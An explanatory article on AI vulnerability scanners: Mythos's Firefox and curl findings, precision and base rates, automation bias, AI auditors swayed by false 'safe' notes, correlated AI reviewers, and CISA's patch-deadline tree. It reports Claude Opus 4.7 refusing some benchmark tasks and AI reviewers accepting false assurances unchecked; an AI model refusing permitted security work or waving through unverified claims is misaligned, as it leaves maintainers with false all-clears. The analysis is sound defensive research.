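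Garrity also wrote that only 15 more findings had been fixed since September, because the ledger's count had gone from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the number of patched findings on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 in September to 629 in November. Garrity's own list has 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes. He is right that Anthropic's records are inconsistent, but the ledger is evidently incomplete and can't show that repairs have stalled. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for comment for its article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) but had no answer by publication.

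Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Anthropic sells the model and a scanning service that uses it. VulnCheck sells help deciding which vulnerabilities to ignore, which is worth more if most AI findings don't matter. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it without releasing details (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic can't publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers. Its ledger instead contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets anyone check later whether the published details match the original ones but doesn't prove that the finding was correct.

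### What Mozilla's 271 bugs measure

Mythos found 271 bugs in Firefox 150, which looks like a very different result from the one low-severity flaw it found in curl in May. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rated 180 of the Firefox bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Before that breakdown was published, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had reasonably but wrongly inferred in April that many of the bugs were probably minor, because Firefox's advisory credited only three CVEs to Claude. Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find under a few shared CVEs, one of which covers 154 bugs, so the number of CVEs is a poor guide to the number of flaws.

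The code's maintainers judged these bugs and changed the code in response to all 271, which is stronger evidence than a contractor's verdict. But Mozilla's definition is fairly generous. Mozilla generally doesn't build an attack to check whether a bug is exploitable. If a test causes certain kinds of memory error, Mozilla rates the bug high and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. Some of the bugs help only an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed part of the browser that displays web pages. Mozilla says that a single high-rated bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

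The 271 findings also don't give an accuracy rate, because Mozilla doesn't say how many candidates it rejected. It does explain why false positives became manageable. Earlier trials, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many to be practical. The newer system has to write and run a test case for each suspected bug, so it can dismiss any it fails to reproduce.

That probably explains part of the contrast with curl, and curl's narrower idea of what counts as a vulnerability probably explains some more. curl may also have had fewer flaws left to find, which makes a tool's findings less accurate even if the tool hasn't changed.

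### Why rare flaws lead to false alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 100 of which contain a vulnerability. A tool flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and 2% of the other 9,900. Of its 278 findings, 80 are real and 198 are false, so its precision is 29%.

Now suppose the same tool scans a cleaner program of the same size, with only 10 flawed functions. It catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,990 sound ones. Only 8 of its 208 findings are real, and its precision has dropped to 4%. The share of functions that are flawed before anyone runs the tool is called the base rate, and the general formula is

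precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the share of sound functions that the tool wrongly flags. When b is small, nearly all the functions are sound, so even a tiny f produces more false alarms than there are flaws to find.

Framelet's volunteers take three hours to check each finding. At that rate, checking the findings for the first program would take 834 hours, or about 10 hours for each real vulnerability. The cleaner program would take 624 hours, or 78 for each real one. At six hours a week, the volunteers would need two years to find eight real vulnerabilities in the cleaner program.

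A better filter helps far more here than a better search. Suppose the tool must make the cleaner program misbehave before it reports a finding, and that this removes 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real findings. About 7 real findings and 10 false ones remain. The volunteers need 51 hours, or roughly 7 for each real vulnerability, and they miss about one that the tool would otherwise have reported.

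A precision figure from one project doesn't carry over to another. It doesn't even carry over to the same project a year later, because each repair leaves fewer flaws to find, and the easy ones tend to be fixed first. A rising share of false positives may therefore mean that the code has improved.

### What independent tests have found

Researchers can measure recall only on code whose flaws they already know. *Revelio* (2026) tested general coding agents on known memory-safety vulnerabilities in large projects. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 found 39% of them, and 60% of its 97 claims were false. Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7, found 53%, and 49% of its 107 claims were false. Each vulnerability cost about $9 to find with Codex and $16 with Claude Code, not counting the cost of people's time to check the claims.

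These researchers were also presenting their own tool, which they say has higher recall and no false positives, so they had a motive to make the alternatives look poor. Newer models may well do better. But if the figures are roughly right, an ordinary coding agent misses about half of the known flaws, and about half of the flaws it reports are false. Anthropic's 94.2% doesn't contradict this, because it comes from different models, different code and a looser definition of a real flaw.

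Some findings are correct only by luck. *DREA* (2026) checked the explanations as well as the verdicts and found the right reasoning in only 45% of detections. At that rate, a model that detects 80 out of 100 vulnerabilities would correctly explain 36 of them. For the other 44, a maintainer would learn that something is wrong but get a misleading account of what to repair.

A second AI model can check the first one's findings, but it discards some real vulnerabilities along with the false findings. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) measured this on 848 hand-labelled suspected flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The table uses the paper's percentages to show what remains for every 100 real vulnerabilities checked.

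| Filter | Real vulnerabilities kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules for known harmless patterns | about 100 | 138 | 41.9% |
| AI model that reads the nearby lines | 90 or 91 | 60 | 60.0% |
| AI model that reads the whole function | 63 or 64 | 32 | 66.5% |

The model that read the whole function had the highest precision but missed more than a third of the real vulnerabilities. The researchers decided that no automatic check was good enough and reviewed every flagged case themselves.

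They also looked for vulnerabilities that their system had missed. They checked by hand a random sample of 50 findings that the final stage had discarded, and found no vulnerabilities. With so small a sample, the true share of wrongly discarded findings could still be as high as 5.8%. From similar samples at the earlier stage, they estimated that the system had caught 89% of vulnerable add-ons and missed about 39. That estimate leaves out flaws that their code analyser never flagged, because there was nothing to sample. A company could run the same check on findings that its own scanner rejects. Checking 50 of them at three hours each would take 150 hours, which Microsoft could spare but Framelet could not.

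Precision and recall also trade off against each other when a model decides what to report. *VulContextBench* (2026) tested seven models on 111 tasks that required exploring a project and identifying the code relevant to a vulnerability. The models usually opened the right code but often left it out of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest precision of the seven but one of the lowest recalls. Its precision was high partly because it reported little, so a buyer who looked only at that score would overrate it.

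Test design can also distort results. Many older tests give the model a function and check whether it can tell if the code is flawed. *VulnGym* (2026) criticises this because a real reviewer has to find the function first. The programming language matters too. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether scanners can rediscover flaws that AI systems have already found in C, PHP and JavaScript projects, and difficulty varied more with the language than with the type of flaw. Such a test can't show how many flaws no AI system has found yet.

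Scores from small tests need extra caution. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) includes 40 code changes known to have introduced a vulnerability, so each one moves the score on that set by 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was both one of the models tested and the judge of whether an agent had found the flaw. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say they haven't measured how much GPT-5.5 favours itself.

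### Why an empty report doesn't show that code is safe

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then ran its own system on curl, which produced 29 reports by the next day and led to six CVEs. Fort's company sells that system and benefits from this result, but the CVEs are real.

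On 14 October, curl's developers fixed a worse flaw, which could let a malicious server run commands on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2* reports that the person who found the flaw exploited it, though curl's developers expect most real attempts to end in a crash. The flaw affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so it was apparently in the code in August, when both scans found nothing.

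The cleaner program in the earlier example shows why this isn't surprising. The tool flagged 208 functions and left 9,792 unflagged, of which only 2 were flawed. A developer who picks one unflagged function can be almost certain that it is sound, but the program still has two undetected vulnerabilities, and an attacker needs only one. Running the same tool again may not help much, since it is likely to miss the same kinds of flaw. A different tool or a human reviewer is more likely to find them.

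An empty report can also mean the tool didn't do the work. In the *Revelio* comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 refused some tasks, so the researchers had to use an older model for part of the results. A scan may also have run out of money, skipped a directory or covered only the default settings. The company that builds Framelet into its hospital servers should therefore ask which files and which version the tool examined, and whether it finished. It can also run the tool on an old copy of Framelet that still has the image-width flaw. If the tool misses that flaw, its empty report on the current version is very weak evidence that the version is safe. If it finds the flaw, the test is less conclusive, because the advisory may have been in the model's training data.

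## Over-trusting and wrongly dismissing automated findings

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's scanning server runs a tool on Framelet, and the tool flags the harmless colour-table routine but misses the real flaw in the image decoder. An engineer who trusts the tool too much may spend a day rewriting the colour-table code and neglect to check the decoder. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with naming this tendency automation bias and dividing it into commission errors (following wrong advice) and omission errors (missing what the aid failed to flag). The opposite mistake is to ignore a tool when it is right, usually because it has often been wrong before.

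The early experiments used simulated cockpits. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic monitor watched for malfunctions. People noticed the monitor's failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They noticed the failures easily when monitoring was their only task. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that two-person crews made both errors about as often as people working alone. A second reviewer of the same verdict may therefore add little.

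### Experiments with analysts and developers

The best evidence about security staff comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a trial of a Microsoft tool that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono gave 167 professional analysts a queue of 25 emails each. One group of 52 worked without the AI. Another 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Each queue included one malicious email that Bono had falsely marked as safe and one harmless email he had falsely marked as malicious.

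| AI verdict | Judged correctly by analysts who saw the verdict | Judged correctly by analysts without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | 86% | 65% |
| False "malicious" | 46% | 52% |
| False "not malicious" | 54% | 83% |

Analysts working alone missed 17% of the malicious emails that the AI had wrongly cleared, compared with 46% when they saw the AI's verdict. Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts are statistically significant.

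The analysts had reason to trust the AI, though. Each queue contained 19 harmless emails that it had correctly cleared and one malicious email that it had wrongly cleared. In the table, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more malicious emails per queue. That is a good trade unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. In a hospital it almost certainly does, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to deal with and a successful attack can close a ward.

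The trial may overstate the effect of the verdict itself. Analysts who saw verdicts also got their emails in a different order, which put the falsely cleared email in a long run of harmless ones and could have made them less watchful. A third group got the same order without verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed that email.

Developers who review code narrow their attention in a similar way. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted defects. Those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of its points and looked mainly at the lines it mentioned. They reported more minor issues than developers working alone but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The model is now old, and most of the defects weren't security flaws. But a better model wouldn't necessarily make reviewers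 look elsewhere, since they also stayed close to the named lines when the supposed AI review listed every planted defect.

Improving AI explanations may not help people judge findings more accurately. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, gave 24 participants a mix of true and false scanner findings with AI explanations. The study compared an older explanation tool with a redesign that had to read the project's code first. Participants found the redesign easier to use, but their accuracy was 53% with it and 46% with the older tool, a difference that could be chance. They trusted the two tools about equally. Nobody worked without explanations, so the study didn't test whether explanations help at all.

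An earlier trial by the same team did include an ordinary scanner. Most participants preferred the AI explanations, but their judgements weren't significantly more accurate with them. The prototype's fixed format sometimes led the model to explain a false positive as if it were a real vulnerability. Ding and colleagues cite another study in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity, even when the explanations were wrong.

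### Why people stop reading findings

A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that reviewers flooded with false positives start to ignore the tool and then miss real issues.

In the cleaner program from the last section, 8 of the tool's 208 findings were real. If Framelet's volunteers check 20 of them at random, there is a 44% chance that all 20 are false. Most people would stop after spending ten weeks of evenings on false findings, and all eight real vulnerabilities would remain unchecked.

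People can also neglect a tool they trust. At Johnson and colleagues' workshop for practitioners, the most experienced survey respondent gave the explanations the highest trust rating of anyone but still called the tool "rather not useful", explaining that people often lack the motivation to start on a thousand findings. SRLabs recommends limiting the number of findings per code change and merging duplicates, because teams learn to ignore a tool whose output is unlimited.

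Maintainers can also keep dismissing reports after the reason for doing so has gone. The quality of the reports sent to curl recovered within a year, so a maintainer who had learned to delete anything that looked AI-written would soon have been deleting reports of real vulnerabilities.

Security practitioners' main concern seems to have moved from false alarms to attacks missed by AI models they trust too much, according to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). One practitioner wanted models tuned to produce more false positives. This would reduce missed attacks at first, but if the extra alarms are mostly false, people will stop reading them.

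### How AI auditors treat true and false notes

AI reviewers can also accept an all-clear too easily. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models that audit code using notes from a conventional code analyser. The test used PrimeVul, a public collection of C and C++ functions that pairs each vulnerable version with its repaired version, so a good auditor flags only the vulnerable one.

Liu and Gao wrote an analyser that lists each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it and anything the function leaves unchecked. They then had models audit the same functions under six conditions:

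1. no notes
2. all the true notes
3. only true notes about the operations that the repair affected
4. only true notes about other operations
5. for vulnerable functions, a false assurance that the missing check was present
6. for repaired functions, a false alarm that the new check was missing

In Framelet, a false assurance might be a note saying that line 40 rejects oversized widths when it does not. The models could have caught the false notes by reading the function. The whole study covers 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

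Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be chance. To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. They later tested seven new models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection for four, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

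False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the check that was reported missing and found it.

The models' written answers support this explanation. deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but in only 28% of its answers to false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually identify false assurances, but it often didn't check them during an audit. However, qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

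Detection rates can hide the effect, because a model that flags nearly everything will do so whatever the notes claim. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction:

asymmetry = (S<sub>false</sub> − S<sub>true</sub>) − (V<sub>false</sub> − V<sub>true</sub>)

S is the share of vulnerable functions that the model labels safe, measured separately with false assurances and with true notes. V is the share of repaired functions that it labels vulnerable, measured separately with false alarms and with true notes. A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would score zero. The seven new models averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of them scored above zero.

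Liu and Gao then tried eight ways of presenting the notes. At first, rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On fresh functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code next to each note didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note.

It worked better to have the model first compare every note with the code, then list the refuted notes in the audit prompt as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested this once on 300 unseen pairs. deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus it rose from 78% to 84%, which wasn't significant.

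The models saw only short functions without the rest of the program, and the researchers invented the false notes. A real analyser's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the models might defer to them even more. The study tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, but none from Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

### When one AI checks another

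Many teams will want a second AI to review the first one's findings. Liu and Gao tested notes from an analyser rather than another AI, but their results suggest being most careful with whatever the first AI has judged safe. If it passes on the statement that another function has already checked Framelet's width, the second AI may accept this without checking. It is safer to have the second AI check that statement separately, quoting the code that proves or disproves it, before asking it for a verdict.

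The review should also start afresh. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied AI systems that sort security alerts and found that a review within the same context could introduce new errors. The researchers' system reviews alerts in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing them. It missed 3.1% of attacks, down from 40.4%. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the separate review.

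Even a fresh reviewer tends to share the first one's blind spots. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of real vulnerabilities. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same one 4% of the time, or 40 times in 1,000. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If the two reviewers' errors were equally correlated, both would miss

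0.2 × 0.2 + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 7.4%

of the vulnerabilities, or 74 in 1,000.

Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same answer. Adding more judges soon helps very little, since by this formula even a thousand would count for fewer than five.

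*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in code. It tested twelve models on 224 programming problems, and they often failed on the same inputs. Majority voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Combining different models helped more than running one model repeatedly. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that coming from different vendors is weak evidence that models err independently, because vendors train on overlapping public data. It also cites a finding that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

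*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives an example of how counting votes among AI reviews can mislead. The researchers planted one bug in a function that interpolates rates, and an AI reviewed it five times. All five reviews raised an irrelevant concern about sorting, missed the bug and declared the function correct.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong and a person knows where to look. When the models agree that a flaw is real, running the doctored image on a clean build gives better evidence than asking a third model.

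### Safeguards and the evidence for them

One safeguard is to form a view before seeing the tool's. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide first. The same approach did little to protect deepseek-chat from false assurances, so the evidence for people doesn't carry over to models. SRLabs starts its own audits by hand and brings in AI later to look for gaps. An incoming report already contains a verdict, but Framelet's volunteers can skip the explanation and severity rating, open the function it names, and write down where the width comes from before they read on.

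A reproducible test can settle whether a reported vulnerability is real, but it is less useful for checking a report that code is safe, because a failed attack doesn't prove safety. The best substitute is probably to ask for the exact line that blocks the attack and then try to get past it.

Disagreeing with the tool should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. If a reviewer can accept an all-clear with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, more false all-clears will get through.

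Liu and Gao's results are a reason to check "safe" verdicts as carefully as alarms, but Bono argues against having people review the emails an AI clears. His analysts mostly agreed with the AI's "safe" verdicts, so he considers their time better spent on the emails it flags. Microsoft's tool already closes the others automatically, which saves a lot of work. But analysts who hadn't seen the verdicts caught 83% of the emails that Bono had falsely marked as safe, so people can catch these errors if they don't see the verdict first. A team that can't check every cleared finding could give its reviewers some of them with the verdict removed.

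Running a tool on an old copy of Framelet tests only the tool. A team can also test its human reviewers by planting known flaws in the code they review, as long as that code never reaches a customer. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) used planted defects to measure what an AI review process had dropped. A version with two blind passes found 22 out of 24, while a single pass found 14. The difference was no longer significant once Kwon accounted for the 24 results coming from only eight cases, each run three times.

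Small tests are imprecise even when their results are consistent. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), twenty repeats could show only that an AI reviewer changed its verdict less than about 16% of the time. Tests that use planted flaws also reveal little about kinds of flaw the testers didn't think to plant.

### Auditing closed reports

A random sample of closed reports, like the one in the study of AI-agent add-ons, can show how many real vulnerabilities a team may have wrongly dismissed. Suppose the server company closed 2,000 findings last year, then picked 60 at random, investigated each one fully and found no real vulnerabilities.

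If a share m of the 2,000 were real, the chance of picking 60 false ones in a row would be about (1 − m)<sup>60</sup>. For m = 5%, that is 4.6%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of its closed findings are real, which still allows about 100 missed vulnerabilities. For a clean sample of n reports, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n.

| Reports checked, none real | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Possible misses in 2,000 | Work at three hours each |
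|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 97 | 180 hours |
| 150 | 2.0% | 40 | 450 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 | 900 hours |

A limit of 5% applies to the closed reports, so the share of real vulnerabilities missed could be much higher. If the company confirmed 15% of its findings, as curl does, it would have confirmed about 350 while closing the 2,000. If 5% of the closed reports, or 100, were also real, it would have missed more than a fifth of all the real vulnerabilities reported to it.

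If one of the 60 proves real, the upper limit rises to 7.7%, or about 154 in 2,000. The company should then find out why someone closed that report and recheck others closed for the same reason.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they overlook 17% of real vulnerabilities, the same rate at which Bono's unaided analysts missed the falsely cleared emails. Then even if they find no vulnerabilities in a sample of 60 reports, the miss rate could be as high as 5.9%. They may overlook more if they know that each report has already been closed, because the closure is itself an all-clear. The company should hide the earlier decision from them and mix in some reports that it knows to be real.

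Framelet's volunteers would do better to recheck the few findings they were least sure about closing, although they couldn't estimate the miss rate for the rest from that sample.

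## Deciding how urgent a confirmed flaw is

The Framelet flaw is real, and the maker of the scanning servers has an update for it. The hospital's IT staff have to decide whether to install it tonight, which would interrupt the wards, or wait for the next maintenance weekend. They also have about 3,000 other known flaws queued. Four published aids can help them, and each measures something different.

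| Aid | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How hard the attack is and how much damage it can do | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | Public facts about the flaw and data on past attacks | The probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit it within 30 days |
| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) | Evidence of real attacks | An entry in CISA's catalogue, or none |
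| SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) | Answers to a few questions about the flaw and the machine | An action or a deadline |

### What goes into a severity score

Version 3.1 of CVSS, which is still widely used, works from eight answers. Four are about the difficulty of the attack: whether it works over a network, whether it needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. Three are about the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. If it doesn't, the formula is

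exploitability = 8.22 × v × k × p × u

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a))

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place

where each letter is a number that the standard assigns to one of the answers. Framelet's flaw on a server that takes images from anyone gets the highest value for every answer. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44<sup>3</sup>) = 5.87, and the total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8.

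The same faulty line is harder to attack in a desktop picture viewer because somebody has to open a file on their own computer. That changes v to 0.55 and u to 0.62, and the score drops to 7.8. Framelet's volunteers don't know who uses their library, so they follow the usual convention for libraries and score a reasonable worst case. The advisory therefore lists 9.8, and the hospital sees that score for all four of its servers.

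A language model can fill in the eight answers that determine the score, but the volunteers should check each one, because a wrong answer is easier to spot than an inflated total. For example, if the model says an attacker needs no account when an ordinary one is required, the score will be 9.8 instead of 8.8. In VulnCheck's comparison, Claude's ratings were much higher than the maintainers'.

None of the eight answers shows whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. CVSS has optional parts for that and for how important the affected machine is, but most published scores leave them out. Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table but considers much the same factors.

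### Likelihood and evidence of attack

EPSS estimates the missing likelihood of exploitation. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, runs a statistical model trained on attack attempts and publishes a new estimate every day for each CVE. The model uses facts such as the vendor, the flaw's age and whether exploit code is public. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos argues in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) that organisations should consider the EPSS score when they decide how fast to patch.

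Many low probabilities can combine into a high one. If the hospital has 100 unpatched flaws with an EPSS of 1% each, and attacks on them are independent, the chance that attackers use at least one somewhere in the world within 30 days is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. EPSS can't estimate the chance that someone attacks this hospital.

The US standards agency NIST has proposed a related measure, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw. It combines the flaw's past EPSS scores. A flaw that scored 10% in each of three successive 30-day periods would have an LEV of about 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 27%.

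CISA adds a flaw to KEV only once it has evidence of exploitation, so KEV contains no probabilities. An entry is a very good reason to hurry, but it appears only after the first victims have been attacked. It also doesn't mean that attacks succeed. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA added the two PHP flaws on 26 October 2026, although the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack as of three days earlier.

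The risk from a flaw depends on how likely an attack is as well as how severe the flaw is. Suppose a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 would stop the hospital's scanning for 240 hours, but has only a 0.2% chance of being used to attack the hospital this month. Another flaw, with a score of 6.5, would stop scanning for 24 hours and has a 30% chance. The expected loss is about half an hour of scanning from the first flaw and more than seven hours from the second, so a team that works in order of CVSS score would start with the wrong one.

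CISA's deadlines don't always follow severity. In mid-October it added four flaws to KEV and gave agencies three days for all of them, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026). One flaw, in Cisco's email gateway, had a severity score of 9.8, while another, in the backup software AhsayCBS, was rated only medium.

### The four questions in Directive 26-04

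SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the method on the view that software makers and operators need different trees because they face different decisions. Each tree leads to a recommended action, so teams don't have to debate whether a flaw scored 7.4 is worse than one scored 7.1.

CISA's version is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026. It binds the civilian agencies of the US federal government and nobody else, though CISA encourages others to copy it. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline from four questions, which CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* defines more precisely:

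- **Publicly exposed:** can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet? Its physical location doesn't matter.
- **In KEV:** does CISA's catalogue list the flaw?
- **Automatable:** can an attacker reliably automate the whole sequence of finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or all the information on the system? Anything less is partial, including a small chance of total control.

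These are all sixteen combinations, regrouped so that the exploited flaws come first:

| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | total | 3 days and forensic check |
| yes | yes | no | total | 3 days and forensic check |
| yes | yes | yes | partial | 3 days |
| yes | yes | no | partial | 14 days |
| yes | no | yes | total | 3 days and forensic check |
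| yes | no | no | total | 14 days |
| yes | no | yes | partial | 14 days |
| yes | no | no | partial | 14 days |
| no | yes | yes | total | 3 days |
| no | yes | no | total | 14 days |
| no | yes | yes | partial | 14 days |
| no | yes | no | partial | 60 days |
| no | no | yes | total | 60 days |
| no | no | yes | partial | 60 days |
| no | no | no | total | next system upgrade |
| no | no | no | partial | next system upgrade |

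"Next system upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, which could be years away.

Under CISA's directive, the deadline for patching a flaw depends on which criteria it meets as well as how many. Meeting three or more always means three days, but a KEV entry alone brings a 14-day deadline and total control alone brings no fixed deadline. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* is therefore nearly right in describing the deadline as depending on how many criteria a flaw meets. The directive is a big change for a team used to patching everything above a certain CVSS score.

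When a flaw is in KEV, gives total control, and is either exposed or automatable, an agency must also do a forensic check for signs that someone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. After attackers exploited two flaws in Citrix's NetScaler gateways in September, Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant advised customers to look for intruders before patching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The check can be hard to do well. Cisco warned that attackers with full control of its email gateway may erase their traces, so administrators should also examine logs kept on other machines.

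### One flaw on two servers

Suppose one of the hospital's four servers is a gateway where outside clinics upload referral letters, and anyone on the internet can reach its upload page. Another is the internal server that only three clerks can reach. Both run the same version of Framelet, and the flaw gives total control on both. The table then gives these deadlines:

| What is known about the flaw | Gateway | Internal server |
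|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not automatable | 14 days | next system upgrade |
| Not in KEV, automatable | 3 days | 60 days |
| In KEV, not automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| In KEV, automatable | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

The CVSS score is 9.8 in all eight cases. If CISA considers the flaw automatable and knows of no attacks, the hospital should update the gateway by the end of the week and can leave the internal server for up to 60 days. If CISA then adds the flaw to KEV, both servers need attention within three days. The hospital therefore has to recheck its deferred flaws whenever the catalogue changes, and a script can do this every morning.

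The internal server's deadline is less safe than it looks. If patients email photographs of their documents and the clerks upload them, a stranger's image can reach the server even though the stranger can't connect to it. The server isn't exposed under the directive's definition, but the IT staff would be wise to treat it as exposed, or to stop the clerks from uploading those files until the update is installed.

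It can also be unclear whether attackers can automate an exploit. Attackers had to adapt their PHP exploits to each target, but CrowdStrike thought that they could write reliable ones for widely used configurations, and a yes-or-no answer can't express that. If an agency had counted from 21 October, when PHP released its fixes, instead of waiting for the KEV entry, the deadline for its exposed servers would have been 24 October with the flaws rated as automatable and 4 November otherwise. The KEV entry set the actual deadline at 29 October.

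### Who supplies the answers

CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, through services such as its Vulnrichment programme. Those answers include whether an attack can be automated and its technical impact, which are mostly properties of the flaw. The machine's owner has to answer the question about exposure, because that depends on how they have set up the network.

Someone still has to check CISA's answers in doubtful cases. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a legal alert for companies and government contractors, warns that information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify. CISA has also taken on a lot of work, with more than 15,000 new CVEs in September alone.

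The hospital can misjudge its exposure by forgetting a machine, for example if a contractor opened a firewall port for a test three years ago and never closed it. An AI tool that reads the network diagram and firewall rules can list the machines that should be reachable, but it will repeat any mistakes in those documents. A scan from outside the network shows which machines actually are reachable. CISA (2026) requires agencies to tag their exposed machines, let CISA scan them, and confirm their list of exposed addresses every quarter.

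The owner also has to find out whether the flaw affects the machine. Cisco's gateway is vulnerable only if an administrator has switched on a service that checks the reputation of attached files and one component is older than a certain version. Another of the October cases was a flaw in the management page of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. Restricting that page to trusted internal addresses makes an attack much less likely. If outsiders could reach the page before, the restriction also changes the assessment of exposure. Palo Alto still recommends upgrading.

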